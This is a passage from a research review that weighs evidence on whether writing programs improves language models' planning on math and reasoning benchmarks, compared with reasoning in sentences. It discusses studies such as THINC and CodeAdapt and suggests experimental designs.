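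The categories are small, though. The test has 253 questions in eight categories, and programs had an overall advantage of only 8.8 points, or about 22 questions, so a modest gain on geometry could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The same problem with different numbers

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise that two problems have the same structure. It calls two problems isomorphic if the same program solves both with only the numbers changed. The bakery question with 300 loaves instead of 200 would be isomorphic to the original. A model that has grasped the structure should solve both equally reliably.

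They used 1,121 GSM8K questions with 6,701 altered versions, and 268 questions from MATH with 1,513 altered versions. The GSM8K scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Sentences, original | Sentences, altered | Programs, original | Programs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 72.5 | 88.9 | 75.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 | 81.1 | 97.0 | 83.5 |
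| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 55.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97.3 | 72.6 | 94.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.0 | 73.8 | 96.8 | 77.0 |

Changing the numbers lowered scores by 17 to 25 points when models reasoned in sentences and by 8 to 20 when they wrote programs. Programs were therefore more robust, but if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, having Python do it could alone explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues are more interested in the drop that remains with programs, which they attribute to failures of abstraction because Python does the arithmetic.

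Much of that drop may have other causes. The answer key is wrong for about 8% of the altered GSM8K questions and 17% of those from MATH, although Zhou and colleagues report that filtering these out changes the drops only modestly. A program may also fail because it doesn't round. If a question asks for the minimum number of boxes and the original numbers divide evenly, a program works without rounding up, but with new numbers it may return 4.2. In a separate run with Llama 3.1 8B, rounding the answers automatically would cut the drop from 14.4 points to about 7.6, if the scores on the original questions stayed the same.

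Failing to round up is still a planning mistake, and writing a program may make it easier to make. A model reasoning in sentences can correct an answer of 4.2 boxes after working it out, whereas a model writing a program has to allow for the fraction before the program runs.

The scores on the original questions are more informative about the scaffolding hypothesis. On both GSM8K and MATH, every model scored higher when it reasoned in sentences than when it wrote programs. Arithmetic mistakes can only have lowered the scores for sentences, so if a right answer requires a sound plan, these models produced sound plans more often in sentences than in code.

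Two things weaken this conclusion. GSM8K is an old and public test, so the models may have memorized some of its solutions, which are written in sentences. Qwen's large deficit may also be partly due to its 2,048-token output limit. Without Qwen, the deficit on GSM8K ranges from 0.2 to 4.3 points, which is small but still contrary to the strong claim.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two smallest non-reasoning models on GSM8K programs. They summarise the result as "consistency without correctness", which is too harsh, because Llama's accuracy on the altered questions rose from 69.2% to about 74.6%. Its accuracy on the originals rose almost as much, so the gap hardly changed. Llama also became more consistent in both success and failure. The number of questions it got right in the original but wrong in at least one altered version fell from 431 to 212, while the number it got wrong in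 every version rose from 20 to 48.

The improvement didn't carry over to MATH or to reasoning in sentences. The models had apparently learned to write better GSM8K programs rather than to plan in a way they could use elsewhere.

The "ceiling" in the paper's title probably isn't a fixed limit. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) describes training on abstract strategies, followed by a stage meant to make execution more reliable. The test used groups of 50 variants of one problem, and GPT-4o judged which strategy each solution followed. After both stages, about 88% of the solutions in a group followed the most common strategy, and accuracy rose as well.

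### Problems that depend on judgement

Some problems are hard because they require a series of judgements, with little to calculate afterwards. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *MuSR*, a test that sets such problems in stories, some of them about 1,000 words long. They tried a version of PAL on only one of the test's three question types, in which a manager has to divide three people between two tasks. GPT-4 read the story, judged each person's skill at each task and how well each pair worked together, and wrote a program to add up the scores and pick the best arrangement.

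Without a worked example, PAL scored 77.2% and reasoning in sentences scored 68.4%. With one example, PAL scored 87.2% and reasoning in sentences scored 88.4%. Sprague and colleagues write that PAL did better in both settings, but their figures show this only without an example. One example of how to reason in sentences removed the program's advantage. The calculation only involves comparing a few small sums, so Python could contribute little once GPT-4 had an example of the procedure.

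The murder mysteries in the same test show that explicit steps can also fail to help, even when they are the right steps. Sprague and colleagues broke each case down by hand, asking GPT-4 separately whether each suspect had the means, a motive and an opportunity. GPT-4 scored 77.6% this way and 80.4% when it reasoned through the whole case at once. With one example, it scored 86.0% with both methods. No code was involved, so this result bears on the weak claim that explicit steps help.

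Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, compared language and programs on visual puzzles. A Bongard problem shows six drawings that fit a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to find the rule. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model the rule and ten of the drawings, and asked it to classify the other two. The model either reasoned in words or wrote a program that measured the images. For a rule such as "elongated", software then adjusted the program's numerical threshold to fit the ten known drawings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy, in per cent, was:

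| Type of rule | Language | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 90.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Number | 87.8 | 75.6 | 83.3 |
| Sameness | 84.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Size | 97.2 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial | 74.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| All | 83.5 | 82.1 | 86.5 |

Language and programs had similar overall scores but opposite strengths. Programs did better on spatial rules and sameness, which a computer can measure, and worse on concepts. They trailed language most on number puzzles, even though counting was one of PAL's greatest successes with text. Python counts reliably only once the things to count have been identified, and Langenfeld and colleagues explain that many of these puzzles require the solver to divide a drawing into parts in an unusual way before counting them.

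GPT-4o, by contrast, did worse with programs in all five categories, possibly because it is weaker at programming. The advantage of programs on spatial rules therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

### Questions in other languages

Writing a program can also move the difficulty from one stage to another. Python code looks much the same whatever language a question is in, so a model that reasons poorly in Thai or Chinese might do better in code. But it still has to understand the question to write the program. Payoungkhamdee, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments*, say the challenge shifts towards generating programs from non-English questions.

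When the programs were assessed separately from the final answers, better code went with more right answers. This is expected when Python runs the programs, because errors in the answers then come mainly from the code. Even so, models trained to write programs did better across languages than models trained to reason in sentences. Translating problems into code was difficult, but apparently less so than reasoning and calculating in a less familiar language.

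Li and colleagues found similar results on a set of Chinese problems, where planning in sentences helped only when the model reasoned well enough in sentences. The Code Llama version of MAmmoTH solved 14.1% of the problems in sentences and 34.7% with programs. Training it to reason in sentences before writing a program, which had helped in English, lowered its score with programs to between 30.6% and 33.6%. The Mistral version was better at reasoning in Chinese, solving 28.4% in sentences, and the same training raised its score with programs from 36.4% to 40.4%.

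### Choosing between code and text

If each form suits different problems, a model could do better by choosing. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested how well models do this on 14 tasks. (The first author is Yongchao Chen, not the Wenhu Chen of the program-of-thought paper.) GPT-4o's scores when they told it to use only text or only code included:

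| Task | Text | Code, run by Python |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38 | 100 |
| Planning a path | 44 | 71 |
| Working out dates | 88 | 64 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 79 |
| BoxLift, a planning puzzle | 57 | 30 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 |

Text did better than code on nine of the 14 tasks, although their averages were almost equal once the scores on each task were scaled to the best score for that task. The researchers suggest three reasons why code can do worse. Correct programs are hard to write for some planning tasks, and one BoxLift program looped endlessly. The code format may also restrict the model's reasoning, which is how they explain the result on dates. Finally, some programs contain ordinary reasoning with a little Python around it.

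The second reason is doubtful, because Codex had done better with PAL than with sentences on a similar task about dates. PAL's prompt included worked examples, while GPT-4o had only an instruction to use code. Letting GPT-4o analyse the question in sentences before writing code raised its score from 64% to 72%, still well below 88%. The prompt clearly matters, but these results don't show that code itself restricts reasoning.

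The Game of 24 illustrates the third reason. The player has to combine given numbers to make 24, which a program can do by trying every combination. Models told to use code often just guessed an expression and checked it in Python. With a different prompt, from the AutoGen framework, GPT-4o scored 88%, again mostly by writing code. The difference in results came from the very different methods the code used under the two prompts.

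Models also choose badly between text and code when they aren't told which to use. GPT-4o with OpenAI's Code Interpreter multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers of intermediate size, where it used text too often. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, made no mistakes on the same problems because they switched to code at smaller numbers.

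Later systems try to improve the choice:

- In *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a small trained model reviews GPT-4o's attempts on 37 symbolic tasks and tells it when to switch or write a more thorough program. GPT-4o's normalised score was 52.1 with text and 69.6 with code. A trained one-time choice between them gave 77.9, and several rounds of guidance gave 86.4. Choosing well therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.
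- Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, have the model rate its own chances with each method before it starts. The choice affected the result on about a quarter of the questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly on 65.3% of those. That is better than tossing a coin, but far from reliable.
- *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on 144 tasks to mix code and text as they work, instead of committing to one at the start.

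### Is poor translation to blame?

Defenders of the scaffolding hypothesis can reply that these failures come from translating questions badly into code, and that the structure helps once the translation is right. Some evidence supports this. *AbstRaL* (2025) describes a method that trains models to reason in a more abstract form. A manual check of all 35 GSM8K questions that one model had answered correctly in ordinary sentences but got wrong with the new method found that every failure came from a small misunderstanding, such as reading "go up to" as "go up by".

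Better translation can also make programs much more useful. Stein and colleagues had a model list the relevant facts in a question before writing the program. According to their table, this raised accuracy on a set of very hard tasks from 4.3% to 12.9%, although their text gives a smaller gain of 4 points. (Both are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the worst tasks.)

The reply is a good answer to the claim that program structure damages reasoning, but it gives less support to the claim that structure improves it. Program form was supposed to help with the parts of planning that involve deciding which quantities matter, naming them and giving them the right values. If models still make most of their mistakes there, the form isn't helping with those parts as it was supposed to. Two of the remedies also add a separate step before any code, which suggests that writing the program wasn't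 enough for the model to interpret the question correctly.

One could test the reply by giving a model the correct quantities and asking it to finish the problem either in sentences or in code that it simulates itself. *MuSR* would suit this test because it generated each team-allocation story from known scores for skill and teamwork. If the model did better with code, that would show that the structure of code helps after the story has been translated into quantities.

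The reply is weaker where the main difficulty is judgement. A program can include the rule that a suspect needs a motive, but the model still has to decide whether the suspect in the story has one.

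## Whether the program does the reasoning or records it

A line such as `has_motive = True` records a judgement that the model has already made, and a whole program can likewise record a plan that the model has already worked out in sentences. According to the scaffolding hypothesis, writing the program improves the plan, which can only happen if the model is still forming the plan while it writes.

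In the bakery example, the program could have one of three roles:

- It can be the solution. The model starts writing Python straight away and decides what to do with the returned loaves when it gets to that line.
- It can be a transcript. The model first explains in sentences that the returned loaves go back into stock, then copies the finished calculation into Python.
- It can be a check. The model works out in sentences that 74 loaves are left, then runs a program to see whether Python agrees.

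Python returns 74 in each case, so accuracy doesn't show whether the program was the solution, a transcript of the model's reasoning, or a check on its answer. Writing in program form can improve the model's first plan only when the program is the solution. A transcript can still prevent arithmetic mistakes, and a check can correct them if the model changes its answer when Python returns a different one.

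### What an interpreter guarantees

A language model's written reasoning may have little to do with the answer that follows it. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) quote a model's response to a problem about John, who sells Lego sets to buy video games. The model calculates that he must have had $200, then answers that he has 0 sets left, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. To guarantee this, they have a language model translate the question into comments and code. An interpreter or another solver then computes the answer from the code.

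The interpreter guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but it has no effect on how the model writes the program, which is the stage the scaffolding hypothesis is about. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage is "still opaque". A model could solve the whole bakery problem in sentences and then write `print(74)`, and the answer would still follow from the program.

The program can also be wrong. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems, whose guarantee holds only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, people judged reasoning that had led to right answers. They rated more than 90% of it fully correct on math word problems, but only 66.7% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. In one case the model correctly answered that Alexander the Great had conquered Karachi, but its reasoning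 included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

In some of their worked examples, the program plainly records what the sentences already say. One example, about whether an apple would sink in water, gives the two densities in ordinary sentences, then rewrites them in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and has the solver compare them. The code adds only that comparison. Codex scored 63.0% on StrategyQA with this method and 72.5% with natural-language chain-of-thought. Among the questions that only natural-language chain-of-thought answered correctly, 29% of the Datalog method's errors involved Datalog syntax, which Codex had probably seldom seen in training.

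Their examples for word problems come closer to using the program as the solution, because each comment states a smaller question and the next line of code computes the answer. Removing the comments made little difference on GSM8K, so Codex could plan these programs without first describing the steps in words.

### What running the code adds

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that a tool lets a model reach solutions it would almost never reach in text alone. Suppose a problem requires the output of a function that returns an unpredictable m-bit string for each new input. A model that can't call the function has to guess the string, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If a model that can call it writes a particular correct solution with probability p, the model without it writes that solution with probability p × 2⁻ᵐ. For p = 0.5 and m = 20, that is about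 one in two million.

Their other argument is that a program can be much shorter than the same reasoning written in sentences. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking them in sentences takes at least one step per number. So whatever the limit on response length, some problems are too large to work through in sentences, even though a program for solving them would fit.

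Both results depend on running the code. Without an interpreter, the model could still write the short loop, but it would have to simulate all ten million repetitions itself. The proofs therefore support the broad form of the execution hypothesis, but they don't show whether writing a loop makes a model more likely to think of the right method.

Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on competition mathematics. They gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems and compared it with a text-only model. Only the model with Python ever solved 15.4% of the problems, while 1.8% were solved only by the text-only model. The text-only model seems to have been Qwen3-8B without the extra training, so part of the difference may come from that training. The advantage was still about 9 percentage points on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as depending most on insight and least on computation.

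Their examples suggest how Python can help with such problems. In one, the model guesses from a simple case that a constant is √3, tests the guess numerically on other cases, and then looks for an algebraic proof. The program is a check, but it can still shape the solution because its output influences what the model does next. Producing that output again requires an interpreter.

### When the model turns to code

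Lin and Xu observed that models with an interpreter often finish most of their abstract reasoning in sentences and call Python near the end. They therefore trained a model with a small bonus for right answers that used code early. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the model's first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy didn't measurably change.

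In this experiment, writing code earlier and more often wasn't enough to raise accuracy. One might expect it to help if models planned better in code than in sentences, but the test is small, and an early program may explore a few cases without replacing the planning in sentences.

Code can also be a small part of a long response. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that responses from two strong reasoning models with access to Python, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, average about 21,600 and 27,400 tokens. Their code blocks average only 137 and 325 tokens, so even 20 blocks would make up less than a quarter of an average-length response.

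Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, asked what distinguishes models that use a code interpreter well. "Extrinsic" properties are telltale words in the reasoning, such as "wait" and "check", and "intrinsic" properties are patterns of reasoning. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal, but all the models broke problems into smaller goals about equally often.

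According to the scaffolding hypothesis, code helps mainly by improving decomposition. Decomposition doesn't explain why some of these models did better than others, though it may still have helped all of them. The study can't measure what code contributes because it compares models with one another and has no matching condition in which they reason in sentences.

In another experiment, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues made the models reason for longer before writing their final program, by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with a word such as "wait". This improved results on mathematics, ordering and optimisation, but had limited benefits on other tasks. The extra reasoning comes before the final program, so the program's form can't explain these gains.

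Tools can make a model's answers more accurate while making its written reasoning worse. Megagon Labs' *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning* describes a study in which tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools won up to 41.5% more often in pairwise comparisons of the reasoning. The proposed explanation is that models with tools use the output as a shortcut and leave out the justification.

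### Training a model to reason through code

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang identify three faults in traces that alternate sentences and code. The code often only checks an answer that the model has already found. The model does some calculations in sentences and copies the results into the next program, where Python can't detect a mistake. The sentences also often describe an algorithm in full before the code repeats it, which makes the code a transcript.

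Hwang, Lee and Kang's model, THINC, is supposed to write one short plan in sentences and then only code, with each program building on the output of the previous ones. They trained it in two stages. First, they had a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, solve problems in this format after seeing three examples. They kept 12,200 solutions that were correct, ran without errors, had at least three blocks of code and used less than half their tokens on the plan, and they trained two smaller models to imitate these solutions. In the second stage, they trained both smaller models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer.

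They tested the models on five sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The average accuracies, in per cent, included:

| Model | How it worked | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Sentences | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Python available, no extra training | 62.6 |
| ASTER-4B | Trained to alternate sentences and code | 73.8 |
| THINC-4B | Trained to reason through code | 78.1 |
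| Qwen3.5-27B, the teacher | Prompted to use the THINC format | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Sentences | 75.2 |

The smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 32.2% with sentences to 42.8% after THINC training.

ASTER is the most useful comparison for THINC because both started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and had similar training. THINC did better on all five tests, with fewer calls to Python (6.1 against 11.1) and slightly shorter responses. Its average score is about 4 points higher, but each average has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The two models also learned from different solutions, which could explain part of the difference.

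The format didn't help immediately. After learning to imitate the teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 48.1%, well below its score before training. Reinforcement learning then added 30 points. The format may have made reinforcement learning more effective, but testing this would require giving a second model the same training in a different format.

Hwang, Lee and Kang argue that THINC reasons through code. Their evidence is that 99.2% of its final answers appear in the output of at least one program, compared with 88.4% for ReTool, a model trained to alternate between text and code. This measure can't distinguish programs that do the reasoning from programs that record or check it. A program that records finished reasoning also prints the answer, and a successful check usually does too. If the answer were 74, even `print(74)` would count.

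In a sample trace, the model chooses the method in sentences, and the code finds the answer. The problem is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. In its opening plan, the model rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then decides to try all the pairs. The first program does so and returns the correct answer, 70. The other four programs check the result in different ways.

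Reasoning in words also continues inside the code. In the second program, a comment explains why the loop can stop early. The prompt instructed the teacher to put its reasoning in comments and allowed it to "think freely" before the first program. Chen and colleagues had seen the same behavior in 2022, when models given no worked examples wrote their reasoning as comments. Reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers, so THINC's training did not favor a short opening plan.

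THINC's recovery from errors is better evidence that it can work without sentences between programs. After its first three programs failed, it reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time, while ASTER did so about half the time after a single failure. This comparison is rough because the two models failed on different problems.

Hwang, Lee and Kang didn't test a version of THINC that writes the same programs without running them. Their results suggest that reasoning through code is a good way to use an interpreter, but don't show that code improves planning without one. On graduate-level science questions, where there is less to compute, THINC scored 66.5% and the original model 66.3%.

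*Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* describes an earlier version of this idea, in which a record of a model's exchanges with a tool replaces sentences. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* reports that a reasoning model often deliberates unproductively when its own conclusions conflict with Python's results, which is another reason to avoid loosely mixing the model's reasoning with Python.

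### Ordinary models with an interpreter

In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach. Their method, CodeAdapt, which was presented at ICML in 2026, lets the model choose between sentences and code at each of up to ten turns. Python runs any code and returns the result. The method needs no change to the model's weights.

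The prompt also contains two worked examples written by the model. The model attempts five training problems several times, and the software tests each of its better solutions by showing it to the model as an example for the other problems. The two solutions that help most go into the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested four ordinary models against related reasoning models on eight tasks. The ordinary models averaged 66.5 with CodeAdapt and 46.6 with natural-language chain-of-thought, while the reasoning models averaged 61.9. With CodeAdapt, three of the four ordinary models scored higher than their reasoning counterparts. On AIME problems, though, the reasoning models did much better, 71.8% to 48.8%. CodeAdapt had one of its clearest advantages on Collie, where the text must follow strict rules, such as ending each sentence of a paragraph with a particular word. A program can check these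 rules exactly, and the model can then correct its draft.

To find out how much the worked examples contributed, Zhang and colleagues chose examples in the same way for chain-of-thought without code. The averages over the eight tasks were:

| Model | Sentences | Sentences with chosen examples | CodeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 53.5 | 68.0 |

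The examples account for 5 or 6 points, and the rest of the method adds 15 to 20. But removing the code also removes the interpreter and the repeated turns. Having the model simulate its programs would test whether writing the code helps, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a version.

Their analysis of Gemini's traces suggests that some of the gain had little to do with code. About 80% of the reasoning was in code on logic puzzles, 20% on AIME and 10% on a word-association task. Gemini rarely used code on the stories from *MuSR*, yet its score rose from 54.2% to 60.6%. Chosen examples without code had already raised it to 58.1%, and the remaining difference of 2.5 points is too small to be very informative on 59 stories.

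### Reasoning that nobody asked for

In CodeAdapt and THINC, readers can at least see the sentences before and between the programs. Reasoning models make comparisons harder because they write a long passage of reasoning before the reply, whatever format the prompt asks for. A model asked for a program may solve the problem in that passage and then write the program to record the solution, while one asked for sentences may use fragments of code in its reasoning. Changing the requested format may therefore change only the reply, not how the model solves the problem.

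Models without a reasoning mode can cause a similar problem. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and answering directly. In 16 of them, the model could still write out its reasoning in the "direct" condition.

To measure the effect, the researchers tested 29 open models in three ways: asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for only the final answer, and forcing a direct answer by writing its opening for the model and stopping the model after 16 tokens. When asked for only the final answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of GSM8K questions, and 63% of those longer answers contained reasoning. Even when the models were explicitly told never to show any working, a third of their answers to mathematics problems still exceeded 16 tokens.

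The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model tested, even with its reasoning mode off. On MATH problems, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers. The model had given long answers to 79% of the requests. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, the expected gain over requested answers is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

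Ariel and colleagues studied only sentences, but the same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose planning in code would improve accuracy by d points, but in a share h of cases the model has already solved the problem in sentences. If the program adds nothing in those cases, the measured gain is (1 − h) × d. With h = 0.8, a real gain of 10 points would be measured as 2 points.

### Which comparisons of code and sentences are affected

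The 2022 Codex experiments are fairly safe from this problem because their worked examples went straight from the question to the program. Codex did the same, so any reasoning in words had to appear in the comments. The immediate-answer scores from that period are probably sound too, because the examples in those prompts gave only the answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples reduced the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

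Prompts that contain only an instruction are a less reliable no-reasoning baseline, because the model may write out its reasoning anyway. In *DUET*, GPT-4 Turbo did as well without a program as when it simulated one. If it reasoned in sentences when it had no program, the result suggests that code and sentences worked equally well, but is little evidence about whether code is better than no reasoning at all.

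Hidden reasoning can't have produced the overall tie in the main three-route experiment, because GPT-4o-mini, Codestral, Mixtral and Gemini 2.0 Flash have no hidden reasoning mode and each showed roughly the same tie. It could have affected the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a reasoning model. The four models without this mode could still have planned in visible sentences before writing the program, since only the sentence prompt ruled out the other format. Hidden reasoning could more easily have affected the follow-up results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because both models can reason at length before replying.

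Zhou and colleagues found that models scored higher with sentences than with programs on the original GSM8K questions, but this finding has a similar weakness because their six models included reasoning models such as GPT-OSS 120B. If such a model had solved the problem before it replied, its lower score with programs may reflect mistakes in copying the solution into code. The non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also scored higher with sentences, and their results are easier to interpret.

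### How to design around it

If a model's reasoning mode can be switched off, researchers could adapt the forced answers that Ariel and colleagues used. They would begin the model's reply with the first line of a program in one condition and the first words of a sentence in the other. They would also have to restrict comments in the program, or the model could write its sentences there. Beginning the reply can change how the model answers, so they would ideally also run the ordinary prompts and report how often the model wrote sentences before its code.

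This won't work for the current flagship models of three leading developers, which no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Researchers could instead train two copies of an open model on the same problems, one to reason in sentences and the other in code, and test both without an interpreter. They could then translate the sentences into code and check both kinds of plan in Python.

Researchers could identify the program's role more directly by editing a trace partway through. Suppose a model has written in sentences that the bakery should add the 6 returned loaves, and a researcher changes "add" to "subtract" before the model writes its program. If the program then subtracts the loaves, it is a transcript of the sentences. If it still adds them, the model has gone back to the question. To test whether the model uses the program to check its answer, the researcher would change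 Python's output from 74 to another number and see whether the model keeps its earlier answer. Both edits require a model whose full reasoning researchers can read and alter, which in practice means an open model.
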